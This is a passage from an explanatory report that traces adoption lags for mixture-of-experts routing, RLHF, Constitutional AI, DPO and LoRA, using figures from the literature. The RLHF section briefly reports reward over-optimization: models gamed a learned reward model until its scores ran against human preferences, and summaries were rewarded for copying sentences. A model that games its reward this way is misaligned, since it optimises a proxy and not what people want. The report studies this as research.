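| GLaM | Dec 2021 | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion | 8% |
| Mixtral | Dec 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Apr 2025 | 400 billion | 17 billion | 4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4% |

GLaM beat GPT-3 on average across 29 language tasks while using about half the FLOP per token. Du and colleagues also report that training took a third of the energy. But GLaM trained on 600 billion tokens and GPT-3 on about 300 billion, so the two runs took roughly the same amount of arithmetic, and the energy saving must have come mainly from newer chips and better software rather than routing. After 280 billion tokens, GLaM roughly matched GPT-3 with about half its arithmetic. That is close to the twofold efficiency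 gain that Gundlach and colleagues take from the literature, though GLaM's training text was also different.

Mistral AI adopted the design for Mixtral, a widely used open-weight model. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) replaced every feed-forward layer with eight experts and used two per token. They report that Mixtral scored 70.6% on MMLU, against 69.9% for the largest Llama 2, with a fifth of the active parameters. Some of that efficiency probably came from a better training recipe than Meta's, since Mistral's earlier dense model with 7 billion parameters already beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU.

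The name "expert" is also a little misleading. Jiang and colleagues found that papers on biology, philosophy and other subjects went to nearly the same mix of experts. The router responded more to syntax. For example, it sent the indentation in code to the same experts each time.

In January 2024, DeepSeek published DeepSeekMoE, which splits the experts into many smaller ones, activates more of them per token and adds shared experts that every token uses. DeepSeek-V3 uses the same structure. The benefit of smaller experts may be modest. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) varied expert size while holding total and active parameters roughly fixed, and the loss changed by about 1% at most. But those tests used small models and started at 64 experts, so they don't measure the gain from moving from Mixtral's eight experts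 to many smaller ones.

Meta first used mixture-of-experts routing in its Llama series with Llama 4, in April 2025, and OpenAI used it in gpt-oss, released that August. In 2026, DeepSeek kept the design in DeepSeek-V4, and Moonshot used it in Kimi K3. Designs vary more among small models, where developers still release new dense models of around 30 billion parameters.

### Testing the explanations for the delay

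Fedus and colleagues wrote that sparse models weren't already widely used because of complexity, training difficulties, communication overhead and the "massive success" of dense models. Du and colleagues added the cost of serving sparse models.

#### Unstable training

The evidence for this explanation is strong, at least from 2020 on. The Switch Transformer diverged when its developers trained it entirely in a 16-bit number format. Keeping only the router's calculations in 32 bits fixed the problem without any loss of speed. Training of their 395-billion-parameter model still broke down sometimes, and they cut it short.

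Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, explain why the problem was hard to study. Small models rarely failed, and large ones cost too much to train repeatedly. They settled on a size in between, where two of six ordinary runs failed, and then added a penalty on large router scores:

router loss = (1/B) Σ (log Σⱼ e^(sⱼ))²

The outer sum covers the B tokens in a batch, and the inner sum covers the experts. All three runs with this penalty were stable, and quality rose slightly, whereas other remedies stabilized training but made the models worse. If a third of runs normally fail, three in a row would succeed by luck about 30% of the time, so three stable runs are weak evidence. The team's 269-billion-parameter model, which set records on a range of language tests, is better evidence.

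Engineers therefore had a plausible fix by February 2022, but developers still saw a risk. Meta chose a dense design over a mixture of experts for Llama 3 to make training as stable as possible, according to its July 2024 paper. Barnett warns that counting only the compute in a technique's first paper misses the later work of making it function at scale. Expert routing is an example, since most of its problems appeared only in models far larger than those of 2017.

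#### Communication between chips

Experts sit on different chips, so each token's vector has to travel to its experts and back. Shazeer's team noted that a cluster's arithmetic could be thousands of times faster than its network. They made the experts larger so that each did more arithmetic for every number sent. Their expert model with the most computation reached 1.56 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, compared with 1.07 to 1.29 trillion for models without experts. The expert models with less computation mostly ran at 0.74 to 0.90 trillion. Network speed therefore limited expert models in 2017, but developers could already design around it.

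Software was probably the larger obstacle. Lepikhin and colleagues write that changing a model's architecture used to mean also reworking the communication between devices. They extended Google's compiler so that a developer marks how to divide a few key arrays and the compiler works out how to divide the others. This helped teams that used Google's compiler and chips, but developers who used GPUs needed their own tools. Jiang and colleagues had to submit changes to vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, so that the public could run Mixtral efficiently.

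#### Serving at small scale

A mixture of experts reduces computation but not memory use. Jiang and colleagues say that Mixtral's memory use depends on all 47 billion parameters, and that expert models suit services that process many requests together. Du and colleagues warn that serving costs rise most when traffic is low.

If the router picks k of n experts, a batch of b tokens gives each expert about kb/n of them. DeepSeek-V3 picks 8 of 256, so a batch of 512 tokens gives each expert only about 16. When a single user generates one token at a time, 248 of the 256 experts in each layer are idle but still take up memory. This explains why people who run models on their own machines were slow to benefit. Large companies had enough traffic to solve most of this problem once their chatbots had millions of users, so the problem can't explain why they waited after that.

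#### Too little training data

Shazeer's team argued that extra capacity matters most with very large data sets. In their multilingual translation test, the expert model did worse than the dense one from English to Korean, which they blamed on repeating a small number of examples too often. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) also reports that mixtures of experts overfit more to repeated data, learning the training text too closely to do well on new text. Training sets have grown from the 100 billion words of Shazeer's largest test in 2017 to 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3. A shortage of data is a good explanation for the delay in the early years, but a much weaker one by the time Google trained GLaM.

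#### Dense models that were good enough

Du and colleagues found that expert and dense models performed about equally well on language-understanding tests at small scale, and that expert models did better only as they grew. A team with a modest budget therefore had little reason to switch. Even a large company had to weigh a twofold gain against the simpler option of buying more chips.

Google's choices support this explanation. In April 2022, four months after GLaM, it published PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters, even though it had the compiler, the chips and more experience with mixture-of-experts models than anyone else. Google may have settled PaLM's design before GLaM's results came in, but by then it already had GShard and the Switch Transformer. Of the ten large models that Cottier and colleagues studied in 2023, all but Huawei's PanGu-Σ were also dense.

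Missing software and small data sets probably explain most of the delay up to 2020. From 2020 to 2022, the main causes were probably instability and too little computation per token. After that, the main obstacle was the risk of giving up a dense recipe that worked. That risk seemed greater as dense models became more expensive, and smaller once Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 had shown that mixture-of-experts models worked.

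### One technique, several lags

The lag in months depends on where the count starts and ends:

| Counting from | to GShard (Jun 2020) | to GPT-4 (Aug 2022 to Mar 2023) | to Mixtral (Dec 2023) | to Llama 4 (Apr 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert layer, Jan 2017 | 41 | 67 to 74 | 83 | 99 |
| GShard, Jun 2020 | 0 | 26 to 33 | 42 | 58 |
| ST-MoE, Feb 2022 | not applicable | 6 to 13 | 22 | 38 |

January 2017 is a better starting point for measuring the lag than 2022, because later papers still use the router and balancing idea published then. Starting in 2022 makes the lag look short by counting five years of fixes as part of the invention. Google's research models used expert layers about three and a half years after the 2017 publication, but in a translation experiment rather than a frontier language model.

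When mixture-of-experts became the default is harder to date. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in July 2024, was still dense. By August 2025, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, Moonshot and OpenAI had all released large open-weight mixture-of-experts models. The switch therefore came between seven and a half and a little over eight and a half years after the first paper.

| Technique | Published | First use by a leading developer | Default use |
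|---|---|---|---|
| Expert routing | Jan 2017 | GShard, Jun 2020 (research); GPT-4, by Mar 2023 (product, from leaks) | by Aug 2025 for large open-weight models |
| Small experts plus shared ones | Jan 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024; Kimi K2, by Jul 2025 | unclear |

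## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: from a 2017 paper to a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took a little over four and a half years to get from a paper to a commercial service. OpenAI helped invent the method and was the first to sell it, and Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, is an author of all three later papers that connect it to InstructGPT, so slow communication between companies can't explain the delay.

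### Comparisons, a reward model and a penalty

The method starts with people choosing the better of two outputs. Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when comparing than when giving scores. A reward model then learns to give each output a number, r, that accounts for the choices. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking by paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability:

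P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the person preferred A, the training loss is

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers A. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B.

In the reinforcement learning step, an algorithm, usually PPO (proximal policy optimization), adjusts the language model in small steps so that answers the reward model scores highly become more likely. But the reward model only approximates people's judgement, and enough training will find answers that score well and that people dislike. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

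R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to prompt x, ρ(y|x) is the starting model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 100 times as likely, the penalty is 0.46. Without the penalty, one of Ziegler's models wrote "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

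In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues measured what happens when the penalty is too weak. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries, but people liked them less and less as training continued. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

### From backflips to summaries

The 2017 experiments covered eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. With 700 comparisons, the robots learned nearly as well as with the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons and gave mixed results, and in Qbert the agent never got past the first level. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody knew how to write a reward function by hand, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

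Christiano's team also found that people had to keep comparing new clips throughout training. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, a Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced very long rallies.

Ziegler's team applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They trained it to continue passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and after 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its text to the original model's 86% to 88% of the time. Summarizing was harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The hired labelers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but they slightly preferred the first three sentences of a post to the model's summary. Ziegler's team suspected that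 labelers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) named data quality as the limiting factor, and the researchers thought that collecting comparisons during training had made it worse. By the time the labeling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The setup was also hard to debug. A mistake in the code reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, and training ran while the researchers were asleep. By morning they had a fluent model that wrote only sexually explicit text.

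Stiennon's team collected comparisons in large batches between training runs, although the Atari experiments had favored collecting them during training. They also trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Labelers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). With 64,832 comparisons, a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Longer summaries accounted for some of the gain, but people still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

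For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to anything a customer might ask. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time over GPT-3, which has the same 175 billion parameters. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, so careful prompting could provide part of the benefit. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, which they also preferred to the full GPT-3, was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of its own size.

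### What filled the four and a half years

The best explanation for the delay in the early years is the lack of a language model worth steering. Google published the Transformer in the same month as Christiano's paper, and OpenAI tried human feedback soon after building each new model. Ziegler's paper came out seven months after GPT-2, and Stiennon's four months after GPT-3. Better language models also made better reward models. Stiennon's paper found that doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling the number of comparisons raised it by 1.1%.

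A project like InstructGPT would probably have produced a much worse assistant in 2019, even though the small InstructGPT model was no larger than the biggest GPT-2 of that year. The small model outperformed GPT-3, but that was a low bar because GPT-3 often ignored instructions. It also learned from a larger reward model, with 6 billion parameters.

The cost of labels is a weaker explanation. Christiano's team put the cost of an Atari run at about $36 for labels and $25 for computing. Stiennon and colleagues called their process expensive. It took thousands of hours of labeling, and training the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. But for InstructGPT, labels and computing together cost only a small fraction of what GPT-3 had cost to train. Getting labelers to judge what the researchers cared about was harder, and took from 2019 to 2020 to solve.

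Doubt that the method would carry over is harder to document, but there were reasons for it. Ziegler and colleagues called their results mixed. Ouyang's team worried about an "alignment tax", where training a model to behave well could make it worse at other things, and warned that a technique with a high tax might not be adopted. Their first models did score worse than GPT-3 on some reading-comprehension and translation tests, but mixing some ordinary pre-training into the reinforcement learning reversed most of the decline.

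OpenAI also spent the last year and a half of this period finding out what customers wanted. It began selling access to GPT-3 in mid-2020, but customers rarely gave the model plain instructions because it didn't follow them well. Labelers had to write the first instructions themselves. OpenAI then offered an early InstructGPT model in its Playground web interface and collected the prompts people typed there. OpenAI dated this release to January 2021 in a passage quoted on the blog The Internet of All Things.

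These customer prompts mattered. Ouyang's team also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The public collections mostly contained tasks that are easy to score, such as classification, while about 57% of what customers asked for was open-ended writing and brainstorming. An outside team with the 2017 paper and a good language model would have lacked this information about what customers asked for.

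### ChatGPT and its rivals

OpenAI released the InstructGPT paper on the day it announced the models in January 2022, according to AIwire (2022), five weeks before the preprint appeared. OpenAI described the launch as the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product, but the models it was selling then were apparently trained without the reinforcement learning step. It released text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, which were trained with the full method, at the end of November 2022. The lag from the 2017 paper was therefore 55 months if the definition of the technique is loose enough to include the January models, or 65 months if it requires reinforcement learning.

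Rivals needed much less time. Anthropic released its chatbot Claude in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, and Meta's Llama 2-Chat followed in July. But Anthropic and DeepMind already had experience with the technique. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-founded Anthropic in 2021, co-wrote the 2017 paper, as did three DeepMind researchers. DeepMind had also described Sparrow, its own chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022 but had not released it. In 2023, these companies were mainly copying the decision to offer such a model to the public.

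### Constitutional AI and direct preference optimization

Later methods each remove a part of the 2017 recipe. *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic published in December 2022, replaces people's judgements about harmful answers with a short written list of principles. The model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, and is then trained on the rewritten answers. A language model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices are used to train the reward model. People still judge helpfulness. Anthropic developed the method partly for speed, since changing the principles doesn't require a new round of labeling. Anthropic said in May 2023 that it had trained Claude this way, so the lag was at most five months, though the company was using its own technique.

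*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), published in May by researchers at Stanford, does without both the reward model and reinforcement learning. Under the penalized reward R, the best possible language model is known exactly. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula can be turned around to express the reward through the two models' probabilities. Putting that into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels the rescaling factor, because it is the same for both answers to a prompt. With w as the preferred answer and l as the rejected one, this leaves

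loss = −log σ(β log(π(w|x) / ρ(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x) / ρ(l|x)))

At the start of training, π and ρ are equal and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. A developer can minimize it with ordinary supervised training code, which makes the method simpler to implement and more stable, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

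"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (Ziegler et al., 2019) gave the formula for the best possible model and used it to check how far its own training fell short. Direct Preference Optimization, a training method that follows from that formula in a few lines of algebra, wasn't published until May 2023, almost four years later. An adoption lag counted from May 2023 leaves out those years.

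Direct preference optimization (DPO) spread quickly after publication. Hugging Face used it in October 2023 for Zephyr, a small chat model built on Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, and Meta used it in Llama 3 in April 2024, 11 months after publication. Meta reported that DPO needed less compute than PPO for its large models and did better on instruction-following tests. The inventors had not determined how well DPO would handle prompts unlike those in training, or whether it would suffer from the over-optimization that Stiennon's team had measured.

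| Method | Who judges the answers | Separate reward model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (2017) | people | yes | yes |
| Constitutional AI | a language model for harms, people for helpfulness | yes | yes |
| DPO | people or another model | no | no |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | a program | no | yes |

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which produced the reasoning models, uses a program to test whether a solution is right. Post-training in 2026 typically combines several of these methods, though the leading developers publish too little to show how much each contributes. The most durable part of the 2017 method is probably its premise that judging an output is easier than specifying in advance what makes it good. Comparisons are still useful for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear. People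 no longer have to make all the comparisons, and training on them no longer requires reinforcement learning.

| Technique | Published | First use by a leading developer | Default use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-feedback training | Jun 2017 | InstructGPT, Jan 2022 (apparently without reinforcement learning); text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, Nov 2022 | by Jul 2023 for chat models |
| Constitutional AI | Dec 2022 | Claude, by May 2023 | unclear |
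| DPO | May 2023 | Llama 3, Apr 2024 | common in open-weight models, unknown for closed ones |

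## LoRA: from a 2021 paper to a standard of open-weight models

Human-feedback training and DPO both change a finished model's parameters, and changing all of them takes about as much memory as pre-training. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Microsoft researchers published it in June 2021, but it became popular only around the end of 2022, when people outside the large companies took it up.

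### A small correction to a fixed matrix

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller data set. In full fine-tuning, every number in every matrix can change. LoRA freezes each matrix W and learns a correction from two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k. The developer chooses the rank r, which is usually small, and the constant α, which scales the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, B and A together have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 trainable numbers. W has 16.8 million numbers, so LoRA trains 0.8% as many.

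Using fewer parameters limits what the correction can look like. If B is the column (1, 2, 0) and A is the row (3, 1, 2), their product has the rows (3, 1, 2), (6, 2, 4) and (0, 0, 0). Every row is a multiple of A because the rank is 1. At rank 16, A has 16 rows, and every row of the correction is a weighted sum of them.

In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) hypothesized that the weight changes a model needs for a new task usually have low rank, meaning they can be described with far fewer numbers than the full weights. Earlier researchers had found that language models still learned well when training was restricted to a small random subspace of their parameters. Hu's team expected exceptions, for example if the new task were in a different language from the pre-training text.

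A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so the correction is zero and the model is unchanged when training begins. Most of the memory saving comes from the optimizer, which stores running statistics for every number it trains but none for frozen ones. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, which is the size of the model at two bytes per parameter. The correction took up 35 MB when saved.

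### Adapters and learned prompts

Before LoRA, researchers already had a way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. Since 2019, they had been inserting small trainable layers, called adapters, into each Transformer block. The extra layers do little arithmetic but have to run one after another, which slows the model down. When Hu's team ran GPT-2 medium on one short text at a time, a pass took 19.8 milliseconds without adapters and 23.9 or 25.8 with them, depending on the adapter design.

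Another approach was to train a few vectors and place them ahead of the user's text. These vectors take up part of the context, and Hu's team found them hard to train. LoRA has neither drawback. After training, the developer can add BA to W, and the merged matrix is the same size as W, so the model runs as fast as before.

The team compared the methods on GPT-3, using WikiSQL, where the model turns questions into database queries, and MultiNLI, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another.

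| Method | Numbers trained | WikiSQL (%) | MultiNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175 billion | 73.8 | 89.5 |
| Vectors before the text | 3.2 million | 63.1 | 88.6 |
| Vectors at every layer | 20.2 million | 70.1 | 89.5 |
| Adapter layers | 40.1 million | 73.2 | 91.5 |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.7 |

WikiSQL scores varied by about half a point between runs, so LoRA tied with full fine-tuning there. On MultiNLI, LoRA and the adapters scored higher than full fine-tuning.

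### Were outsiders waiting for open weights?

Microsoft had access to GPT-3, and the LoRA paper includes experiments on it, so the lag for research use was zero. Outsiders could not download GPT-3. Hu's team released code and models for RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, and the largest of these they tested had 1.5 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning takes roughly 12 bytes of memory per parameter (two for the parameter, two for its gradient and eight for the optimizer's statistics), or about 18 GB for a model of that size. That fits on one good graphics card, so outsiders had little need for LoRA.

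LoRA first caught on in image generation. The parameters of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, became public in August 2022, and users soon wanted to teach it their own faces, objects and styles. Hugging Face's *Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models (LoRA)* credits the developer Simo Ryu, known as cloneofsimo, with first trying LoRA on it, around the end of 2022. *Introducing LoRA* (cloneofsimo, andreasjansson and colleagues, 2023) reported that training took as little as eight minutes and produced files of about 5 MB, while DreamBooth, the method people had been using, took about twenty minutes and produced files of several gigabytes. It also reported that LoRA was better at styles and worse at faces. Replicate, which published the comparison on its blog, was starting to offer LoRA training, but the admission about faces makes the comparison more credible. By mid-February 2023,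 Hugging Face had released its own scripts, as He (2023) reported in *Hugging Face Releases LoRA Scripts for Efficient Stable Diffusion Fine-Tuning*.

Language models followed in March. Meta had released LLaMA in late February, and on 13 March a Stanford group announced Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. The group said Alpaca cost less than $600 to reproduce (Willison, 2023). Eric J. Wang uploaded the first files of *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023) the same day. *Alpaca-LoRA* reproduced the Stanford training within five hours on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

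Wang built on PEFT, Hugging Face's library of fine-tuning methods that need little compute, which became open source on 25 November 2022 according to the *PEFT* entry in a directory of AI tools. LoRA reached LLaMA about 21 months after the LoRA paper came out and less than three weeks after LLaMA's release.

These dates support the idea that LoRA's adoption was waiting for open weights, but that can't be the whole explanation, because earlier open models set off nothing like the rush of March 2023. Google's T5, with 11 billion parameters, had been public since 2019. EleutherAI's smaller GPT-J came out in the same month as the LoRA paper, and OPT and BLOOM, both about as large as GPT-3, followed in mid-2022. OPT and BLOOM were too big for most people to run, and the smaller models were much weaker than GPT-3. LLaMA was different because, according to Meta, even its 13-billion-parameter version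 beat GPT-3 on most tests.

The main obstacle to wider use of LoRA was therefore probably the lack of a model small enough to run at home and good enough to be worth the trouble. Ready-made software helped, but Ryu had written his own LoRA code for Stable Diffusion without it. Alpaca also gave people a specific example to copy.

### QLoRA and the single graphics card

LoRA still has to keep the frozen model in memory, and the largest LLaMA was too big for one GPU. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, May 2023) solved this by storing the frozen parameters in 4 bits each and keeping only B and A in 16 bits. Fully fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA takes 780 GB of memory, at 12 bytes per parameter. With QLoRA it took less than 48 GB, the capacity of one professional GPU.

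Four bits can represent only 16 values. A model's parameters roughly follow a bell curve, so QLoRA spaces the values so that each represents about the same number of parameters. It splits the parameters into blocks of 64 and stores a scaling constant for each block. Storing the constants at 32 bits would add half a bit per parameter, so QLoRA compresses them too, which saves about 3 GB on the largest model. During a calculation, it converts the parameters back to 16 bits.

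Dettmers and colleagues also found that shrinking the LoRA corrections saves little memory. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the 4-bit model took 5,048 MB and the LoRA matrices 26 MB. Adding corrections to every layer therefore took little extra memory, and the team found that doing so was necessary to match full fine-tuning. Hu's team had corrected only the attention matrices, mostly those for queries and values.

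The best-known result was a chatbot called Guanaco, trained in 24 hours on one GPU. With GPT-4 as the judge, its largest version reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on 80 prompts. The margin of error was 4.4 points, and the score changed by about five points depending on which model's answer GPT-4 read first. On a larger set of 953 prompts, ChatGPT scored slightly higher. Guanaco scored 62.2 on MMLU, against 63.4 for the LLaMA model it started from, so the training had improved its conversation but not its knowledge.

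The claim that QLoRA matches full fine-tuning rests on tests of models with at most 3 billion parameters. For models with 7 to 65 billion, Dettmers' team instead compared QLoRA with ordinary 16-bit LoRA, and the average MMLU scores were nearly identical (53.1 and 53.0).

### Serving many versions of one model

A company that keeps B and A separate from W can offer many specialized models while storing little more than one full copy. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up 354 GB with LoRA, compared with 35 TB as full copies.

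They also warned that a merged matrix W + BA serves only one version, so requests for different versions can't share a batch. The solution is to leave the matrices unmerged. For request i, with input xᵢ and corrections Bᵢ and Aᵢ, the service computes

yᵢ = W xᵢ + (α/r) Bᵢ(Aᵢ xᵢ)

The first term is the same calculation for every customer and can run as one batch. The second differs for each customer but adds only 0.8% to the arithmetic in the 4,096 by 4,096 example. A 2023 system called Punica worked this way. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 study by John Schulman and colleagues, reports that the serving programs vLLM and SGLang now work this way too.

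Apple uses the same idea on phones. In June 2024, three years after the LoRA paper, it described an on-device language model in which each feature, such as summarizing or proofreading, had its own adapter. The model had about 3 billion parameters and was far from a frontier system. The phone loads the adapter it needs, which typically takes up tens of megabytes.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

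LoRA's early results came from tasks that are easy for modern models. Biderman, Portes and colleagues tested it on harder ones in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on code and mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or about 100 million tokens of questions and answers. They tried ranks 16, 64 and 256 and tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for every method. The table gives the best scores they reported on HumanEval for code and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, for mathematics.

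| Training data | LoRA, rank 256 (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Raw mathematical text | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| Code questions and answers | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Math questions and answers | 63.4 | 64.2 |

LoRA did clearly worse than full fine-tuning on raw text. On questions and answers it caught up, but only at rank 256, which gives up much of the saving because it trains 12.5% as many numbers as a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds. On the code questions, LoRA reached only 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64. Biderman and colleagues also found that the changes full fine-tuning made to the matrices had a rank 10 to 100 times as high as in typical LoRA settings.

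Thinking Machines reached a more favorable conclusion. Schulman's team fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and measured the loss instead of scoring answers. On small and medium-sized post-training data sets, high-rank LoRA had nearly the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Lower ranks kept up initially, then fell behind, starting with the lowest. With large training batches, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at every rank. It also needed a learning rate about ten times as high, so anyone who reuses the settings from full fine-tuning will underrate it.

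LoRA's performance also depends on which layers it corrects. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, correcting only the attention matrices, as in the 2021 recipe, worked less well than correcting only the feed-forward layers, even with the same number of trainable parameters (about 0.25 billion).

Schulman's team attributes the difference between the studies to capacity. A neural network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a language data set contains roughly 1 bit of information per token. A rank-256 correction to the Llama model has 0.7 billion parameters, enough for about 1.4 billion bits. That is far too little for 20 billion tokens of raw text, which fits the losses that Biderman's team found. But a rank-64 correction could hold about 350 million bits, more than enough for the 73 million tokens of code questions and answers, and LoRA still did much worse at that rank, so capacity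 is only part of the explanation. Generated code may also be a harsher test than the loss, because one wrong token can break a program.

The strongest result was in reinforcement learning, where LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Schulman's team trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each. When the only feedback on an attempt is whether its answer was right, each attempt supplies about one bit. The training therefore supplied about 320,000 bits, far fewer than the 3 million numbers in even a rank-1 correction. The team predicts that LoRA could also reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that learned from 5.3 million attempts, but had not tried it.

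LoRA also saves computation. For an N by N matrix, a training step takes 3N² multiply-and-add operations with full fine-tuning and 2N² + 6Nr with LoRA of rank r. With N at 4,096, LoRA needs 67% as many operations at rank 16 and 79% as many at rank 256.

Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in these findings because its first product, Tinker, is a LoRA training service (Kellogg, *ThinkyMachines*, 1 October 2025). But mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, an outside replication, also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, for both supervised and reinforcement learning with little data.

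### Does LoRA protect what a model already knows?

Fine-tuning can damage skills that the new data doesn't cover, and users often choose LoRA to limit this. Biderman's team tested whether it does, using three sets of common-sense and science questions. After training on raw code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% and the rank-256 LoRA model averaged 61.7%. After training on mathematics, there was hardly any difference.

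A model that learns less of a new task will naturally forget less of what it already knew. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) therefore compared models that fitted the new task equally well, and found that LoRA still caused less forgetting, except at high learning rates, where it could cause more. But *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that a model trained with plain LoRA still lost much of its older skill, and that penalizing changes to important parameters reduced the loss by about 4 percentage points. In one comparison in *Least but not Last* (2026), LoRA and full fine-tuning reached the same accuracy (about 93%), but LoRA caused slightly more forgetting (6.6 against 5.3 on the forgetting measure). In another, it caused much less (0.4 against 2.7). LoRA's protection evidently depends on the task and settings, so a developer has to test for it.

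### How widely people use it

Public measures of LoRA's use are indirect. The software site dev.co listed 21,400 stars for PEFT on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, but stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) mentions a growing number of ready-made LoRA files on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, but gives no total. LoRA's inclusion in software tools is better evidence. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* describes PEFT as part of the company's main libraries for language and image models, and its *LoRA Without Regret* shows users of its post-training library how to reproduce Schulman's results. *RL Learning with LoRA*, by kalomaze, describes LoRA's recent addition to prime-rl, an open-source reinforcement learning library.

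These uses all adapt a model that somebody else has already trained. LoRA isn't suited to pre-training, which starts without a useful W to correct and uses far more data than a small correction can absorb. A frontier developer could use it for post-training, but there is little public evidence that any does so for its flagship models. A company with thousands of GPUs has less need to save memory and more reason to avoid a slightly worse model. Some closed developers may still use LoRA without saying so.

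| Technique | Published | First use by a leading developer | Default use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Jun 2021 | Microsoft on GPT-3, Jun 2021 (research); Apple's on-device model, Jun 2024 (product) | by May 2024 for adapting open-weight models; no evidence for flagship training |
| QLoRA | May 2023 | unclear | in Hugging Face's libraries from May 2023; common on single GPUs |

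## Speculative decoding and other methods of serving models

A company that runs a chatbot can cut its costs by changing how its software schedules requests and uses memory, without changing what the model has learned. Several of these serving methods reached large services in under a year, but speculative decoding, the best documented of them, may have taken two years. One would expect serving methods to have the shortest adoption lags of all, because they need little or no retraining and save money immediately.

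### A small model guesses, a large one checks

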